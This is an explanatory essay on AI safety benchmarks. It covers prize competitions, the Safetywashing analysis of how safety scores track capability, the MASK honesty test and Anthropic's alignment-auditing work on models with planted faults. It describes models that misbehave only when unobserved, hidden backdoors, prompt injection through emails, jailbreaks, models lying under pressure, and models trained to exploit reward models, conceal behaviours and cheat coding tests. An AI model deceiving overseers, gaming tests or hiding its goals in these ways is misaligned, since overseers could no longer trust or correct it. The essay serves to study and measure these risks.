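In October 2022, the Center for AI Safety's *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas* offered $50,000 to $100,000 for each winning idea, and between $100,000 and $500,000 in total. Entrants needed only a short write-up and did not have to build a dataset. The center wanted benchmarks that would motivate or advance research that reduces existential risks from AI. The judges were Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, who had worked on the 2016 list, and Collin Burns, a researcher on honesty in language models. One commenter hoped that prizes of this size would attract serious work from people outside the safety community, which earlier, smaller prizes had mostly failed to do.

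The competition closed before anyone could find out. Its money came from the Future Fund, a charitable fund that depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and FTX went bankrupt that November. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's announcement on the forum LessWrong asked whether the competition would be cancelled and was told that it hadn't been. But Oliver Z, who posted on behalf of the center, eventually confirmed that FTX's collapse had ended the funding.

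The Center for AI Safety tried again in March 2024 with SafeBench, a contest funded with $250,000 from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. This time it wanted finished benchmarks or thorough write-ups with source code. It also required entries to separate safety clearly from capabilities, so that the contest would not encourage general advances in AI. Hendrycks was again a judge, along with Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, Bo Li of the University of Chicago and Mark Greaves of AI2050, a programme that funds AI research.

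The Center for AI Safety announced the results in a 2025 newsletter issue, *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, which reports nearly 100 entries and eight winners. The judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be and how easily people could evaluate its results. *Challenges or prizes related to top problems*, an independent directory of competitions, also lists suitable difficulty, fine-grained scores and working code as criteria. Existential risk, the stated purpose of the first prize, is not among these criteria.

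| Benchmark | Prize | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | 40 professional-level hacking challenges in six categories |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | 97 tasks and 629 security tests for agents that handle untrusted data |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | Eight kinds of backdoor attack on language models, in seven scenarios |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications, for an AI agent to exploit |
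| JailBreakV | $20,000 | 28,000 text and image inputs designed to defeat the safeguards of models that accept images |
| Poser | $20,000 | 324 pairs of models, in which one of each pair misbehaves when it is unlikely to be caught |
| SAD | $20,000 | Over 13,000 questions about a model's knowledge of itself and its situation |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Laboratory protocols containing mistakes for a model to find and correct |

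Poser and SAD are the most directly connected to existential risk. Poser scores methods for identifying which of two models is only pretending to be well behaved, using nothing but the models' internal workings. A more capable system that pretended in this way might wait to misbehave until nobody could stop it. The connection is still uncertain, because researchers deliberately trained the misbehaviour into Poser's models. SAD tests, among other things, for evaluation awareness, which a model would need in order to behave well only when people are testing it.

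BackdoorLLM also deals with hidden behaviour, but there an attacker has installed it. Hendrycks warns in his post that hidden behaviour a model develops on its own might take a very different form, so methods for finding backdoors might not help.

The two hacking benchmarks matter to existential risk if a model could use such skills to escape human control, or if someone used it to attack vital infrastructure. The scores measure some of the skill but not whether a model would use it. Cybench's challenges come from contests for human security experts, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*, and government institutes in the US and UK already use them. BioLP-bench is less directly connected to catastrophe. Someone making a biological weapon would need to correct faulty protocols, but so would any other biologist, and the weapon maker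 would also need materials, equipment and the intention to kill.

AgentDojo and JailBreakV are the least directly related to existential safety. AgentDojo tests whether an attacker can take over an agent by hiding instructions in the data it reads, such as an email. Today such an attack would usually lose somebody money or expose private information, but it could be catastrophic if agents controlled weapons or power grids. JailBreakV tests whether users can get past a model's safeguards. How dangerous that is depends on what the model could then help them do.

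By this measure, the two most relevant benchmarks both won second prizes. The Center for AI Safety called them "outside-the-box" and hoped to see more like them. It explained the first prizes by emphasising large datasets, applicability to the most advanced models and relevance to "safety challenges we face today". These are sensible criteria, but they are much closer to the 2016 selection rule than to the purpose of the 2022 prize.

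Half of the winners also measure capabilities that developers should not try to improve as a way to make models safer. A model that scores higher on Cybench, CVE-Bench, SAD or BioLP-bench could generally do more harm. These benchmarks are diagnostic, whereas the strategy of steering the field depends on benchmarks whose scores researchers try to raise.

It is also unclear how much new work SafeBench produced. Researchers could enter a benchmark they had already written a paper about if they had released it after the competition opened, so some entries would probably have existed anyway. Oscar acknowledges this problem with prizes in general in *AI safety prizes*, a proposal for new prizes discussed in August 2026. Oscar recommends using enjoyable problems, famous endorsers and plenty of publicity, and running any prize through an organisation that is very unlikely to go bankrupt.

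### Who sets the agenda

Very few people made most of these choices. Hendrycks co-wrote the 2021 list, rated the problems, directed the organisation that ran both competitions and judged both. The competitions used the list's four headings as their categories, with systemic safety renamed "safety applications", so the prizes probably shared any gaps in the list. The first competition ended because one funder went bankrupt. Researchers who think the greatest danger lies elsewhere could reasonably object that a small group has turned its opinions into what looks like a neutral measurement.

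Supporters of benchmarks can reply that a few respected people set the agenda even without them. For example, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered prizes for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it actually knows. According to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the center assessed 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. The contest had no benchmark, so the center's own researchers had to decide whether each idea was promising. A newcomer whom they turned down could argue with them but had no agreed way to prove them wrong. With a benchmark, the newcomer could publish a better result, and the benchmark's designers would have to accept it or explain what was wrong with their test.

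This reply is convincing about how people judge solutions, but much less so about how they choose problems. A benchmark shifts some power from the experts who assess results to whoever decides what the test should measure. That decision can last for many years, as it has with the gridworlds. It could have mattered a great deal for transparency. A funder who followed the 2022 ratings closely would have put transparency near the bottom, although some researchers believe that they have to understand models before they can usefully measure their safety. If the low ranking was a mistake, competition on the other problems' leaderboards could not have corrected it, because none of those scores would have shown what the neglected work might have found.

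## The case for scoring only what capability does not already improve

Safety researchers can work hard to raise a benchmark score and achieve little if it would have risen without them. Developers keep training larger models on more data, and larger models tend to do better on almost any test that rewards knowledge or reasoning. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues argue that a safety benchmark of this kind leads researchers to spend their time on something the rest of the industry would have improved anyway, and lets a developer present a more capable model as a safer one even when nobody has worked on safety.

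Hendrycks conceived and framed the paper, so it amends the strategy of steering the field with metrics rather than rejecting it. Researchers would still compete on scores, but only those that reflect differential safety progress, meaning improvement in safety beyond what growing capability would bring anyway. Suppose a model scores 60% on a test of truthfulness and its larger successor scores 70%. If the trend among earlier models suggests 69% for a model that capable, the developer can announce a ten-point gain, but only one point could be differential progress.

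Safetywashing can be unintentional. Ren and colleagues think that people often count work as safety research because a safety team did it, and that companies and grant applicants have reasons to describe capability research as safety. One of their examples is BBQ, a test of social bias. In half of its questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, and a biased model will guess from a stereotype. The other half can be answered from the text, so those questions mostly test reading comprehension. BBQ includes them only for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on them as a safety measure for its Gemma models.

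### One number for capability

To find out how common the problem was, Ren and colleagues needed a measure of general capability. They ran 26 publicly downloadable chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and tests of common sense and medical knowledge. The results form a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not count for more.

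They then reduced the twelve columns to one with principal component analysis. This technique gives each benchmark a weight and adds up each model's weighted results. It uses the weights that spread the models' totals as widely as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always produce a larger spread. These weights are the first principal component, and a model's total is its capabilities score. Mixtral 8x22B scored highest, at 4.85, and Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a tiny model, scored lowest, at −7.56. A score of zero is the average for these 26 models.

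Ren and colleagues' capabilities score captured 70.8% of the variance in the matrix. If the twelve benchmarks were uncorrelated, a single score could capture only about a twelfth (8%), given enough models. If every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation r, the share would be (1 + 11r)/12. The average correlation between capability benchmarks was 0.675, which gives 70%, close to the observed share. A single score captures this much because a model that is good at medical questions is usually good at word problems too. The remaining 29% includes individual strengths, such as being unusually good at mathematics.

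The last step was to calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark. This measure compares the models' order from most to least capable with their order from safest to least safe. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation for n models without ties is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). For example, if five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, four of them have ranks that differ by 1, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. Near 0%, a model's capability rank does little to predict its safety rank.

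Ren and colleagues reversed some scores so that higher always meant safer. As a check, they also compared safety scores with the computing power used to train each model, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 models.

### Which safety scores followed capability

The results date from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced all those in the sample. Even then, GPT-4o was clearly more capable than any of them.

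| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises moral considerations in everyday situations | 82% | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% | 83% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 79% | 80% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 78% | 77% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resists attempts to get past its safeguards | −28% to −43% | −9% to −23% |
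| MACHIAVELLI | Does less harm and seeks less power in text games | −50% | −32% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% | −67% |
| WMDP | Knows less that would help someone make weapons | −81% to −88% | −83% to −91% |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the full study were closely related to capability. One of these was ETHICS, which Hendrycks himself had worked on. It followed the capabilities score almost as closely as MMLU did (83%) and more closely than the mathematics benchmark MATH did (62%), even though both were among the twelve benchmarks that made up the score. GPQA's designers intended it for experiments on scalable oversight, but it soon became a standard test of capability.

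A small change in a metric could greatly change its correlation with capability. In one version of TruthfulQA, models write their own answers, and "I have no comment" counts as truthful. Scores on this version had only a 33% correlation with capability, but this rose to 73% when answers also had to be informative.

Benchmarks that seemed to test the same property could also correlate with capability in opposite directions. ANLI, a set of reasoning questions that people wrote to fool the best language models of its day, is supposed to measure robustness, as the jailbreak tests are, but its correlation with capability was 82%. Image classifiers showed the same pattern. Their ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 98% with their accuracy on a collection of difficult natural photographs, but −42% with their resistance to tiny, deliberately calculated changes to an image. Questions that were hard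 for older models had apparently become ordinary capability tests, but attacks aimed at a particular weakness had not.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, scored so that wrong answers count as safe. Its strong negative correlation with general capability is what one would expect from any test of scientific knowledge scored this way. Ren and colleagues consider it hard to use for safetywashing, because simply training a larger model makes the score worse. However, a developer could improve the score by making a model worse at everything, so a good score is informative only if the model has kept its other abilities.

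Weakness may also explain some of the jailbreak results, since a model can resist an attack by being unable to produce anything the attacker could use. Among base models, which developers have not yet trained to chat or refuse requests, the correlations on the same tests were much more negative, at −62% to −79%. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies reports that more capable models now tend to be slightly more robust, but that the large improvements come from companies deliberately investing in defenses, such as separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations. The correlation seems to have changed sign, but Davies's account still supports the argument that robustness requires separate work.

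*PropensityBench* (2025) tests agents' inclination toward dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safety, which is also consistent with the argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the most capable models tested and also one of the most inclined to misbehave.

### Accuracy disguised as calibration

Calibration is the clearest example of how a safety score can include capability by accident. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. This matters for safety because people need to know when to rely on a model.

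The Brier score, a common metric, is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose Model A gets 90% of its answers right and always reports 90% confidence. Its Brier score is 0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09. Model B gets 60% right and always reports 60%, so its score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but A's score is far better because A answers more questions correctly.

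This is because the Brier score is the sum of two terms. Let c be the confidence a model reports and p the share of answers at that confidence that are right. The calibration term is the average of (p − c)², and the refinement term is the average of p(1 − p). Both models have a calibration term of zero, so their scores come entirely from refinement. Suppose Model C also gets 90% right but reports 100% confidence every time. Its calibration term is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and its refinement term is 0.09, for a total of 0.10. This overconfident model gets a much better Brier score than Model B, which is perfectly calibrated.

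Ren and colleagues found this effect in real chat models answering MMLU questions. The Brier score had a 96% correlation with accuracy, while root mean square calibration error, the square root of the calibration term alone, had a correlation of only 20%. (They reversed both metrics so that higher meant better calibrated.) They accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on a single model, but they still recommend calibration error because mixing in accuracy makes the Brier score a noisier measure of calibration.

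Dropping the refinement term to remove capability from the score also removes some information that matters for safety, which their example doesn't show. Another model might be right 60% of the time but report 100% confidence in all its right answers and 0% in all its wrong ones. Its calibration error would be zero, the same as Model B's, but it would be far more useful to someone deciding which answers to trust. Only the refinement term distinguishes the two models, so refinement reflects more than accuracy.

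### The bitter lesson

Ren and colleagues ask designers of new safety benchmarks to report how strongly the benchmarks correlate with capability and to look for properties that have a low correlation with it. They ask developers to call a model safer only if they have made differential progress, and to recalculate the correlations as training methods change.

Ren and colleagues could instead have let researchers use any benchmark and asked them to compare safety methods only on the same model. They doubt that such a rule would last. Early research on image classifiers' resistance to blur, noise and similar damage used metrics that adjusted for general accuracy, but later researchers went back to metrics that didn't. If a score becomes popular enough, someone will raise it by training a better model. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer benchmarks with the adjustment built in, such as calibration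 error.

Ren and colleagues base their argument about where to direct research on "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton observed that as computing power becomes cheaper, methods that use more of it overtake methods that depend on researchers' ingenuity. Ren and colleagues argue that if a benchmark captures a safety property well and its score rises with scale, the property will probably improve in future models without help from safety researchers, who should work instead on problems that will remain or get worse. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post introducing the paper, the team adds that little computing power may be available for safety during a period of very fast, automated AI research, so safety researchers should not use it on goals that amount to making models more intelligent.

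A high correlation with capability can be both a success for past safety research and a reason not to fund more research on the same problem. The post describes the ideal as a training method that makes as many safety properties as possible improve along with capability. If someone invented a method that made larger models steadily harder to jailbreak, jailbreak tests would become highly correlated with capability, and researchers could move on to another problem.

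Ren and colleagues also do not claim that greater capability makes AI safer overall. A more capable model may repeat fewer misconceptions but also contain more information about making weapons. The second change could easily outweigh the first, and an average of safety scores might not show this.

### Separating honesty from accuracy

The post recommended that if a truthfulness test mixed accuracy, honesty and calibration, researchers should build one that measured only honesty or only calibration. The honesty test MASK is an attempt to do this. It scores honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts. Suppose a country's poverty rate is 11%, and two models each write 9% in a press release for a politician who wants a lower figure. TruthfulQA would mark both answers wrong. MASK would score a model that believes the rate is 9%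 as honest but inaccurate, and one that knows it is 11% as accurate but dishonest.

Ren and colleagues tested the separation on 27 models from five families. Training compute had a correlation of 87% with accuracy but −60% with honesty, so larger models tended to lie more by this measure.

The second correlation is partly an effect of the scoring, because cases where a model has no consistent belief don't count as lies, and small models have many such cases. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models in the study, lied in 13.1% of cases, the lowest share of any model. But it was explicitly honest in only 13.9%, and in the remaining 73% it either evaded the question or had no clear belief to contradict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases and was explicitly honest in 47.6%. Llama does much better than Claude on the headline score, but among cases that were clearly honest or clearly lies,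 Claude was honest 64% of the time and Llama 51%.

To address this problem, Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis without the examples on which a model had no belief, which weakened the negative correlation. They also tried a stricter test, giving the model each pressure prompt ten times and counting even a single lie against it. With both changes, the correlation disappeared. There is therefore good evidence that honesty did not improve with scale in these models, but much weaker evidence that it got worse.

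They also checked whether the benchmark was detecting lies. After GPT-4o answered the pressure prompts, they asked it whether its answer was true, in a way meant to remove the pressure. Its admissions and denials agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the clearly honest or dishonest cases. This is reassuring, although a model willing to lie in the first answer might also lie in the second.

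Scores on a useful benchmark for differential progress should rise with safety work but not with scale, as MASK scores did. Instructing the models to be honest raised the score of Llama-2-7B by 12.2% and that of the larger Llama-2-13B by 8.8%. Adjusting their internal representations to favour honesty raised the scores by 6.6% and 13.1%, respectively. These gains didn't require a larger model, which is what Ren and colleagues wanted from a safety benchmark. But MASK doesn't count evasions as lies, so some of the improvement could have come from models becoming more evasive rather than more truthful.

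MASK later became part of a public ranking, the Risk Index, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced in late 2025. The index averages six tests, including MASK, MACHIAVELLI, a measure of overconfidence and a test of resistance to jailbreaks. All four resemble measures that had low or negative correlations with capability. Gemini 3 Pro led the center's capability rankings for text and images but came ninth on risk, while Claude Opus 4.5 was second on capability and had the lowest risk score. At least among those models, having the most capable one wasn't enough to earn a developer a good place on the index.

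### How much a correlation can show

A low correlation with capability does not necessarily make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Safety scores assigned at random would have a correlation of about zero. A careful test with too few questions might too, because noise hides whatever relationship exists. Ren and colleagues' method can identify benchmarks that mostly measure capability, but designers still have to show that the remaining ones measure safety.

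The paper calls a correlation below 40% low. For comparison, it notes that students' mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. This is a good reason to call 80% high, but it doesn't explain why the boundary should be at 40% instead of 30% or 50%. A sample of 26 models is also too small to support such a precise boundary. With a measured correlation of 40%, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0% to 69%. Even that interval is too narrow, because the approximation treats the models as independent, and eight of them belonged to the Qwen-1.5 family. The correlations for ETHICS and TruthfulQA are far enough above 40% for this not to matter much, but a benchmark like AdvGLUE++, a set of altered language tasks with a correlation of 46%, could fall on either side.

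Rank correlations also ignore the size of the differences. If the most capable model scored 91% on a safety test, the next 90.9% and so on down to 90%, the correlation would be 100%, but no company could claim much of an improvement. The blogger nostalgebraist raised this point in a comment on the team's post and suggested that it would be clearer to also report how much scores vary between models. Adam Khoja, one of the paper's authors, largely agreed, replying that when scores vary little between models of different capability, a deliberate safety method will usually produce a much larger change, so the benchmark is harder to misuse. Scores on MACHIAVELLI, for example, hardly varied between models.

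A more serious difficulty is that the correlations describe past models, while researchers want to know about future ones. Correlations can change quickly, as TruthfulQA's did. At first, larger models did worse on it because they had picked up more human misconceptions. Among later models, the larger ones did better. If someone had calculated the correlation early on, TruthfulQA would have looked like an ideal benchmark for safety researchers to work on. The team expects the same reversal for sycophancy, which had one of the most negative correlations in the study. If that happens, scale could solve a problem that now seems stubborn.

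A safety benchmark's correlation with capability also depends on which models are tested. Another commenter, shash42, pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer, and developers may have applied more safety research to them, so the correlation could reflect that research rather than any natural effect of capability. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models that had received special safety training. Khoja accepted that the choice of models matters, as does the choice of capability benchmarks, and said the method makes most sense for models trained with similar techniques. He called the correlations "a practical starting point" for working out which problems will persist. Using them widely would require some caution, because Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that one agent-safety score's correlation with MMLU fell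 from 0.85 to 0.16 as they increased their sample from nine models to 20.

If shash42 is right about the cause, the advice to work on something else could be harmful. Suppose newer models score better on some safety measure because each company's safety team works to improve the score before every release. Scores would correlate strongly with capability, and a funder might conclude that capability gains were solving the problem. If the teams then stopped this work, the next model could be less safe. Researchers could check for this effect by comparing models of different sizes that a company trained in the same way, which is roughly the comparison Khoja prefers.

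### The quarrel with alignment theory

Even a stable, high correlation with capability may mean either that capability improves the safety property or that the benchmark misses the part of it that capability doesn't improve. MT-Bench uses a language model to judge answers to 80 sets of questions, and more capable models give better answers. Someone worried about extinction is more likely to fear a system that understands what people want but pursues something else once they can't stop it, which MT-Bench can't test for. Its 79% correlation with capability would be the same whether or not larger models were becoming more trustworthy.

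Ren and colleagues acknowledge that if dangerous edge cases persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. But they use the high correlation to question whether alignment with human preferences is a distinct safety problem. An alignment researcher could just as well conclude that the problem is real and the benchmark is poor. The bitter lesson argument applies only if the benchmark captures the property well, which the correlation can't establish.

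This dispute is part of a broader attack on what Ren and colleagues call alignment theory, the use of long chains of abstract argument to predict how deep learning will behave and to choose research problems. For most of the areas they studied, they set out "dubious intuitive arguments" on both sides. One argument for working on adversarial robustness is that attackers will always find new weaknesses, and one against is that a superintelligent system wouldn't fall for simple tricks. Both sound plausible, but the data supported neither for the whole area, since ANLI scores rose with capability and jailbreak scores didn't. Ren and colleagues conclude that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm for guiding ML safety research" and that measurement should replace it. They make an exception for speculation about possible dangers, which they credit with useful ideas such as corrigibility,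 a system's willingness to let people correct it.

The paper makes a good case against anyone who claims to know from first principles which benchmark scores will rise with scale, but it is a weak test of alignment theory as a whole. Hendrycks wrote the opposing arguments himself, and the team did not collect theorists' advance predictions and count how many came true. Many of the arguments also concern systems much more capable than any of the 26. Nate Soares, for instance, has argued that a system's capabilities may carry over to unfamiliar situations better than its alignment does. The correlations come from ordinary benchmark questions on weak models, so they provide little evidence for or against this.

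Defenders of theory can also point out that the results fit one of the listed arguments, that knowing what is moral doesn't make an agent act morally, as intelligent sociopaths show. Scores for recognising moral considerations rose with capability, while scores for sycophancy and for conduct in text games fell. Ren and colleagues noticed the pattern but warned against relying on such distinctions without testing them. A year later, MASK depended on a similar distinction, between the knowledge a model has and the statements it tends to make. Other researchers had drawn that distinction in 2021, before anyone had measured it on a large scale, and measurement later showed that it mattered in practice.

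Measurement also helps little before a benchmark exists. Ren and colleagues left out transparency, anomaly detection and trojans (another name for backdoors) because these areas had no well-established benchmarks. Anyone deciding whether to build the first benchmark in one of these areas would have had no correlation to consult, only an argument about what was likely to go wrong.

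## The case for measuring progress on planted faults

Alignment auditing means investigating a model to find hidden, unwanted goals or behaviours. It had no standard benchmark in August 2025, when Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed a way to build one in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*. Researchers would train known faults into test models, set an AI agent to find them, and count how often the agent succeeds with different tools.

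### Research without a score

Marks begins by comparing alignment with what he calls the "numbers-go-up" fields of machine learning. People who design model architectures try to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for a given amount of training compute, and people who design reinforcement learning algorithms try to raise the average reward in standard environments. Marks accepts that someone could game these metrics, for example by building assumptions about the test environment into an algorithm, but says that this matters little in practice and that the field doesn't need a council of senior researchers to decide which improvements in perplexity are real.

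An alignment researcher might say that the goal is for AI systems to behave robustly as their developers intend. The researcher would probably see models flattering users or cheating on coding tasks as only test cases for a general solution. Whether fixing one of these problems counted as progress would depend on how the fix worked.

Marks blames four problems on this vagueness. The field is hard to expand, because newcomers don't know what to work on. Nobody can tell which lines of research deserve more investment, so people argue about, for instance, whether interpretability is working. Researchers defer to a few prominent thinkers, who have limited time to advise others, disagree with each other and may be wrong. Finally, people can't easily tell whether their own project is going well until they publish it and see how others react.

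Marks proposes redefining the job of an alignment auditing researcher as building tools that make auditing agents more successful on a standard set of test models. For example, researchers who study how two models differ (model diffing) might now apply a technique to some models and see whether the results look right. Marks would have them give the technique to an agent and measure whether the agent more often discovers, say, that a model trained to write insecure code has also become malicious in other ways.

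Marks's proposal scores auditing methods, whereas a benchmark like MASK scores models, so a developer can raise a MASK score by changing the model. An auditing method's score could still rise for the reason that worried Ren and colleagues, since a more capable agent will probably find more faults with the same tools. Researchers can allow for this by comparing one agent's results with and without a tool.

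Marks was imagining that much of the necessary work had already been done, especially building good test models, which might take a lot of labour and creativity. The tests would also have to change as AI systems and training methods changed. He claimed only that the success rate of auditing agents "has the right shape to be a progress metric".

### Why a known answer helps

Suppose a model has ten faults, and an audit reports eight, of which six are real. The audit's precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 6/8, or 75%. Its recall, the share of the faults it found, is 6/10, or 60%. With an ordinary model, auditors can estimate precision by checking each report, but they can't calculate recall because they don't know that there are ten faults. A researcher who planted the faults knows what they are, and can count both the faults the audit missed and its false alarms.

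Anthropic had tried this with human auditors in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). One team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue high scores from a reward model, a second AI system that rates responses during training. The team invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring any recipe that contains chocolate, and trained the model to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which suggested that it had learned the general goal. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

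Three teams found the answer. On the most successful team, one researcher found the key training documents in 90 minutes. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. Anthropic warned against drawing strong conclusions from this difference, because a real model's training data may not contain a convenient explanation of its faults.

People can play such a game only once, since afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh every time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Marks, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) introduced three agents that carry out auditing work by themselves. One of them investigated the same reward-seeking model many times with different tools. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data seemed to help it most. Marks thought that researchers' new ability to compare tools this way mattered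 more than the agents themselves.

### AuditBench

When Marks made his proposal, there was only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits. The following year he and other researchers, most of them connected with Anthropic, released 56 more in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). To make each one, they planted one of 14 behaviours in a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. Some behaviours are easy to notice, such as constant flattery. Others appear only in particular circumstances, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

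They planted each behaviour in two ways. One was to train the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed an assistant behaving in the intended way. The other was to train it on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a fictional AI system had shown the behaviour, and then tell the model that it was that system. They then used a milder or a stricter form of further training to teach each model not to admit its behaviour. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two forms of concealment training.

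The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that much stronger ones have since overtaken. It could always write instructions for the test model and talk to it. After producing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it had to submit ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tested the basic agent on its own and with each of 12 additional tools. They ran each of these 13 configurations 16 times on each test model, for a total of 11,648 runs.

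| Tool added to the basic agent | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | A helper model writes many varied scraps of text for the test model to continue | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | A helper sets up many conversations, and the test model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | A helper writes many questions with the opening words of a reply, which the test model must continue | 51.6% |
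| None | Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | The agent has to write each input itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri | The agent reads reports from a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adjusts the test model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

Each rate comes from 896 runs. If those runs were independent, the standard error for the basic agent would be about 1.6 percentage points. The actual error is larger because 64 runs share each behaviour, so the half-point differences in the middle of the table are indistinguishable from noise. The advantage of the scaffolded tools is much too big to be explained by noise.

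The remaining tools read or alter the model's internal activity. For example, a sparse autoencoder breaks this activity into features that people can label, and an activation oracle is a language model trained to describe it in words. On the document-trained models with milder concealment training, the five internal tools, including honesty steering, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by more than three percentage points.

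The models trained on conversations and given the stricter concealment training were the hardest to audit. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool improved on the basic agent by more than 2.1 points. This result probably matters more for existential safety than the 58% at the top of the table, since a dangerous system might also be good at concealment.

AuditBench gives full marks to an agent that guesses correctly once and wrongly nine times, so it counts misses but doesn't penalise false alarms. Planted faults would allow it to do both, but penalising false alarms would be difficult because Llama already had quirks of its own, and a guess that doesn't match the planted behaviour may accurately describe one of those.

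Marks had also complained that, with only one good test model, his team had to develop its agents on the same model it later used to evaluate them. AuditBench's designers set aside 12 of the 56 models for developing tools, but the overall success rates include those 12. One of the 12, a document-trained model that is sceptical of AI regulation, provides one of their best examples for interpretability. The basic agent found the behaviour in one run out of 16, and the agent with a sparse autoencoder found it in eight. This may somewhat overstate the autoencoder's benefit, because the model was one of those the team used to choose the autoencoder's settings.

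### Tools that work but don't help

Running a full agent is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without one. They ran each tool on a fixed set of inputs, gave the results to a language model, and asked it for ten guesses at the planted fault. In another test, a judge that knew the fault decided whether individual results pointed toward it. Some tools did well on these tests but gave the agent little or no help, a mismatch the team called the tool-to-agent gap.

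One reason was that the agent made poor use of good tools. It never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could choose the opening words of the test model's reply, it often picked words that the model would probably have produced anyway. The scaffolded versions removed much of this difficulty by generating a large batch of varied inputs whenever the agent called them.

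Other tools distracted the agent. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the test model about a third as often as the basic agent did. They found a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the basic agent. But they found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for the basic agent.

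Sometimes the agent had the evidence and didn't recognise it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Checking an idea about what is wrong with a model is easier than coming up with the right one.

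This is the best evidence so far that researchers can learn something from Marks's metric. Anyone who read a few transcripts from honesty steering could have mistaken the confessions for success. The team could see that the tool made the agent worse only by counting correct answers over many runs, with and without it. The average did not explain why, so they also had to read what the agents had done.

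The gap also depends on the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues expect it may narrow as agents improve, which could change the ranking of tools. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had raised a related concern in a comment on Marks's post. A tool might help an AI agent a great deal by making up for its lack of persistence or insight, but be of little use to human auditors, who could try harder.

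### Objections to the metric

Richard Ngo objected to making alignment a field that measures progress by rising scores, but others accepted that aim and doubted this particular measure. Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, expected most auditing methods to succeed nearly always or almost never on any given test model. On this view, raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 60% matters little, and researchers should instead look for faults that current methods can't find at all, and then for a technique that finds them easily. Capabilities research can progress by combining many small improvements, but Roger thought auditing might need a different trick for each kind of fault. He also thought that building good test models was most of the work and that the agents added fairly little.

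Marks agreed that the test models were the hard part. He defended the agents because they let one researcher repeat an audit several times during a project, which human auditors can't do once they know the answer. He also took intermediate success rates more seriously than Roger did, although he wasn't sure how much the disagreement mattered.

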